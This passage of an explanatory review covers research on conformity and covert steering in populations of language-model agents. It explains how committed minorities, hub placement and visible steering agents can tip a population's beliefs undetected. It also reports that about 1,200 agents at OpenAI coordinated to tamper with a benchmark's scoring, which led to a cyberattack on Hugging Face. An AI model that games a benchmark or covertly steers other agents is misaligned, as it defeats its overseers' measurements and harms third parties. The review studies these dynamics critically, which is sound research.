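| Reflection: ask the model to double-check | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored reconsideration: change an answer only for a reason the model can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Empowered persona: tell the model to think independently | +4.5 | −9.5 |
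| Devil's advocate: add a peer with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Reasoning first: work through the question before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Apart from reasoning first, every method gained resistance only by losing receptivity, and their results fell close to a single downward line. Hussain and Nielbo had designed anchored reconsideration specifically to avoid this trade-off, but it failed too. A confident group looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so an instruction to be more sceptical applies in both cases.

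Whether reflection helps overall depends on how often peers mislead an agent and how often they correct it. Suppose an agent meets 100 questions where it is right and its peers are wrong, and 100 where it is wrong and its peers are right. Reflection would save about 8 correct answers and prevent about 15 corrections. The two situations are equally common when an agent is as accurate as its peers' shared answer, so reflection would make such an agent less accurate. It helps only if misleading peers are about twice as common as helpful ones, which could well be true if someone has planted misleading agents in the group.

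Earlier work had suggested that models tend to need more help resisting correction than accepting it. Qu, Fu and Hu found in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) that, compared with a group whose answers were mixed, a unanimous group changed models' answers more when it was wrong than when it was right. They also found that asking models to reason or reflect did not reliably reduce the harmful changes while preserving the helpful ones.

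Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that reasoning helps when a model can derive the answer. On MMLU subjects where it can, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning first raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that depend on recall, neither changed measurably. Reasoning did no better than the other methods on GPQA, where the models rarely completed a correct derivation, or on SimpleQA, where there is nothing to derive. The researchers divided the subjects after noticing the pattern across datasets, which weakens the finding, but an independent rater given only the written criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

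A derivation helps because it gives the agent evidence that did not come from its peers. Looking something up or running a program should do the same, and Hussain and Nielbo expect these to work better than a derivation, though they have not tested them. Telling an agent to be firm is a poor substitute. In a test by Cho and colleagues with groups of five agents, those told "Please be stubborn" changed their answers to factual questions 55% of the time, as often as those told "Please be agreeable".

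Derivations can't help agents choose songs, because there is no correct answer to derive, yet the reasoning models in Hashemi's experiment still followed the crowd less. For such choices, Banerjee's remedy of hiding the earliest choices seems more promising. If the first few hundred agents chose without seeing any counts, later agents would start with a fairly accurate picture of what the population likes. Hashemi and colleagues showed the counts to every agent in their influenced worlds from the beginning, so the number of independent agents this would take is still unknown.

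## Steering a population of language-model agents

Agents that choose without looking at the others can keep a population from copying a few early mistakes. But if those agents all insist on the same option, they become a committed minority, a small group that keeps its position whatever the others do, and may pull everyone else towards that option. The nomads in the Feldman model also ignored the others, but each kept a different course, so together they promoted no single direction.

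### Conventions without a leader

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) uses the naming game, a standard model of how groups settle on a shared word. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list of letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt records its last five interactions but describes a game with one partner and never mentions a population. Agents therefore have a reason to match whomever they meet, but no reason to seek wider agreement.

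Populations of 24 agents agreed on one name out of ten. So did populations of up to 200, and populations that chose from the whole alphabet. All the agents in a population ran on the same model. As with the headings in Vicsek's model, no single agent picked the winner. But some names won far more often than others, so chance alone did not decide the outcome.

### A bias that tests of single agents miss

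To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two names, Q and M, and asked thousands of agents with empty memories to choose one. None of the four models had a detectable preference, yet most populations of agents running these models settled on M.

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Populations settling on M (of 40) | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
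|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The preference appears only once agents have past interactions to remember. After one interaction, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated a name that had matched and dropped one that had not, whichever name it was. After two failures, agents returned to M more often than to Q. An agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q 45% of the time. Small differences like this add up as agents interact, but questioning agents one at a time, with no history, would not reveal them.

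The evidence is weaker for Claude than for the Llama models. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

### How many committed agents it takes

The last two columns of the table come from populations that had already agreed on a name. Flint Ashery and colleagues then introduced committed agents, which always gave the other name, and looked for the smallest number that converted everybody. That number depended on the model and on which name the population held. Llama 3.1 populations resisted any minority below 42% when they held M, but abandoned Q even without committed agents.

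Centola, Becker, Baronchelli and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people in 2018 and found a threshold of about 25%. Claude's 21% is close to that, while the Llama models range from far below it to 67%, a majority. The 2% figure for Llama 3 deserves some caution because its agents remembered three interactions instead of five, which left committed agents less to overwrite, and because it comes from three runs instead of ten.

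The threshold also varies among human groups and is not always 25%. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite observational studies with thresholds from 0.3% for some changes in language to 40% for gender conventions in company leadership. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites a later experiment in which measurable features of a group of people predicted its tipping point.

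### Position counts for more than numbers

In those games any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. Querying a language model for every move would have cost too much, so they used recorded probabilities of choosing each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories. These probabilities came from four models, and each population again used only one model. The agents chose between words such as "old" and "young", taken from a benchmark of social stereotypes.

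On the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five neighbours and a few hubs had up to 100. The median committed minority needed to overturn a convention was 2.6% of the population when it held the hubs, 16% when the researchers placed it at random, and 35% when it held the least connected positions.

In all three cases, the population tipped when committed agents made up roughly a sixth of those the others encountered. The program picks a link at random and has the agents at both ends play, so an agent with 50 links plays ten times as often as an agent with five. The top 2.5% of agents average 55 links, against 8.6 for the whole network, so they fill about 16% of the places in interactions. The 35% of agents with the fewest links fill about 16% to 18%. If this holds more widely, a herder gains as much by amplifying a few agents as by adding many.

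The size of the committed minority needed to replace the stronger word also varied by model. When every agent could meet every other, the median was 17% for GPT-4o and 44% for QwQ-32B. When each agent had only four neighbours, the median fell from 29% to 13% for Phi-4 but rose from 24% to 31% for Llama 3.1. In 27 of the conditions tested, committed agents had to make up at least 95% of the population to replace the convention.

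### When the pressure ends

An attacker would much prefer a population that stays converted after the committed agents leave. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They assigned one of two opinions to each of 50 agents, all running on the same model. At every step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which opinion to support. The agent had no memory and was not shown its own previous opinion.

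Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described most of the choices well:

probability of choosing A = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is the model's own bias towards A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

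Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a slight preference for A. When opinion is evenly split, an agent chooses A 60% of the time, so support for A grows. When 80% support B, m is −0.6 and an agent chooses A only 12% of the time. That is less than A's current 20%, so support for A falls to about 4% and stays there despite the bias. If h were 0.4, an agent facing the same majority would choose A 31% of the time, and support for A would recover. With β at 2, the population can get stuck against its bias only if h is below about 0.27, and with β at 1 or below it can't get stuck at all.

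For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell on the wrong side of this line, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting populations with 95% support for the opinion the model disfavoured. The line separated fairly well the populations that kept that opinion from those that recovered.

The researchers then added stubborn agents and later removed them. On one question about gender and sex classification, 35 stubborn agents converted a population of 50 Gemma agents, which kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The paper uses the phrase "small numbers" of adversarial agents, but 35 is 41% of the enlarged group. For some other opinions, fewer than 10% were enough.

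The formula also implies that fairly few agents could tip a population back. In the example with β at 2 and h at 0.1, it would take 15 stubborn supporters of B to tip a population of 50 that had settled on A. Once they had left, six stubborn supporters of A would be enough to reverse the change, because the model's own bias would help them. Somebody would first have to notice the change, which testing agents one at a time would not reveal.

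This paper uses "misaligned" in an unusual sense, to describe a population that holds the opposite of the opinion it would choose if it started evenly split. The opinions include a preference between cats and dogs. The simulations show that a majority can override a model's preferences, including those on political questions. The claim that a majority would also override a trained refusal to do harm is an extrapolation from these results.

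Part of the measured "collective memory" may also be a delay in the population's response. In one experiment, the researchers varied the number of stubborn agents and gave the population 50 steps to settle after each change. If a step means one agent's choice, as it does elsewhere in the paper, each agent had chosen only about once before the next change.

### Larger groups and stronger models

An earlier study by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), measured the majority force when the options were arbitrary. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that groups of 50 GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents always reached full agreement and that GPT-3.5 Turbo groups never did. The majority force weakened as groups grew, so each model had a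 critical size beyond which agreement failed. That size was over a thousand agents for the strongest models.

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that more capable models follow majorities more closely, but Hashemi and colleagues found nearly the opposite when agents chose songs. The most likely explanation is that a more capable model is better at using whatever information it has. It follows other agents' choices consistently when the prompt contains nothing else, and gives those choices less weight when the prompt also contains lyrics to judge.

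### "Programmable" beliefs

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) let agents argue in words. They study what they call programmable collective belief control, which means interventions designed to shift a population's beliefs predictably towards a target. Their 200 "human-like" agents were language models with profiles based on Reddit users, though the paper does not name the model or models used. Another 80 agents argued throughout for the side that began in the minority. The results after 50 rounds were as follows.

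| Topic | Position promoted | Support without steering | Support with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The steering agents made up 29% of all participants but did not win a majority on any topic. He and colleagues explain the differences by saying that weak consensus is easier to overturn, but their figures do not fit this. Without steering, 89% of the agents favoured capitalism and 80% favoured feminism, yet of the two, only the consensus on capitalism gave way.

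The visibility of steering agents mattered more than their number, much as position did in the naming game. In a separate run with 50 human-like agents, a single steering agent raised support for its side from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone saw its posts. In another test, on abortion, groups of 5 or 20 steering agents among 200 had no detectable effect, and an effect first appeared with 40.

Some of the steering agents' influence remained after they left. When 80 of them left after 10 rounds, the final shift was about 1 percentage point, and when they left after 30 rounds, it was 5.5 points. The paper calls the second result equivalent to leaving them in place, though it is less than half the 12.5-point shift in the main abortion run. The simulation ran for only 20 rounds after they left.

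He and colleagues name four properties that they say make such steering hard to detect:

- Indistinguishability: the agents' posts read like human posts.
- Persistence: beliefs stay changed after the agents have left.
- Contextuality: the same campaign has different effects on different topics.
- Configurability: an operator can vary the number of agents, their timing and their style, so different campaigns can produce the same result.

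The simulations give some support to the last three as descriptions of influence but do not test the first. The paper cites a table of high accuracy scores as confirmation, but those scores measure how well models label the stance of a post. The claim that people cannot recognise machine-written text comes from earlier research. He and his colleagues also ran no detector, so their claim that detection is difficult rests entirely on argument. They recommend looking for coordinated timing, unusual network patterns and sudden shifts in the whole population's views.

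### Populations that mix models

A real system may combine a strong model with cheaper ones. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, put eight agents from each of three models in one naming game and filled each agent's memory with its own model's label, a meaningless string of letters. In all seven model families they tried, the strongest model's label won most often. In groups with two models and 12 agents of each, the stronger model's label won 81% of the time for Claude and 67% for GPT-5. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the games, which is close to chance.

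None of these agents was committed to any label. The researchers attribute the result to larger models repeating the majority label in their memory more consistently, so other agents receive it more often and drift towards it. An operator who adds a few larger models to a population of smaller ones may therefore steer the population by accident. The experiment used equal numbers of each model, so it does not show how few larger models would be enough.

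Mixing models can also make agents move away from a peer's answer. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) compares single-model and mixed systems on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and scores each peer for both its influence and this "backfiring".

### Does a game with nothing at stake exaggerate the effect?

An agent that must choose between the letters Q and M has no reason to resist switching, since neither letter is wrong and it loses nothing by changing. De Marzo accepts this as a limitation but told Dolan that the set-up measures "conformity in its purest form", and that goals or rewards should make coordination easier. That is a good answer if the agents' goal is to agree, but a goal of being right gives an agent a reason to hold out.

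In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how each of eight small open models changed its confidence in a true, false or unsettled claim after hearing one peer, then used the measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. Up to 10% of the agents were committed, meaning they always gave the claim a 95% chance of being true. They moved the population's average confidence by at most 15 percentage points, and Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents fragment a population without capturing it.

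The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. Dhayalkar counts a population as agreeing when the standard deviation of its confidence is below 0.12. If the calculation includes the committed agents, and they make up 10% of the population and stay at 0.95, the standard deviation would be 0.135 even if every other agent were at 0.5. The failure to capture the population is more convincing, though a 10% minority would also have failed to overturn many of the conventions in the naming game.

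Even when there was a right answer, four of the eight models' populations came to believe false claims, because each exchange slightly raised their confidence. Dhayalkar found that the overall connectivity of the network made almost no difference. Passaro and colleagues' largest effect came from moving committed agents to the hubs, which is a separate question from overall connectivity, so the two findings are compatible even though Dhayalkar's title seems to contradict theirs.

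Another objection, raised by Barrie and Törnberg in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), is that the agents may be reproducing published research. When they described the naming game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model they asked described the game as being played against one partner. They also argued that agents following a memorised script would keep to an established convention, yet committed minorities overturned established conventions.

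The reply is persuasive about tipping. The source of the behaviour matters less for security anyway, because the population has switched even if its agents are repeating what they learned from a textbook. It matters more for prediction, because agents may behave differently in a situation that resembles no known experiment.

### Agents on live platforms

Large populations of agents already interact outside the laboratory. Passaro and colleagues cite studies of Moltbook, a social network where hundreds of thousands of agents form communities in which some have far more connections than others. If influence there works as it does in the naming game, a few central accounts could sway the population far out of proportion to their number. Passaro and colleagues also cite an investigation of about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026. Those agents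 organised joint projects to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark, which led to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

These cases show that agents can coordinate at scale, but not that a committed minority led them. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) explains why observation alone cannot settle this. On live platforms, people intervene, the software favours some posts over others, and nobody controls the mix of models or the timing. The paper describes an experiment that avoids these problems by using a simulated news feed modelled on Moltbook, in which the researchers separately vary how many likes an item shows and where it appears.
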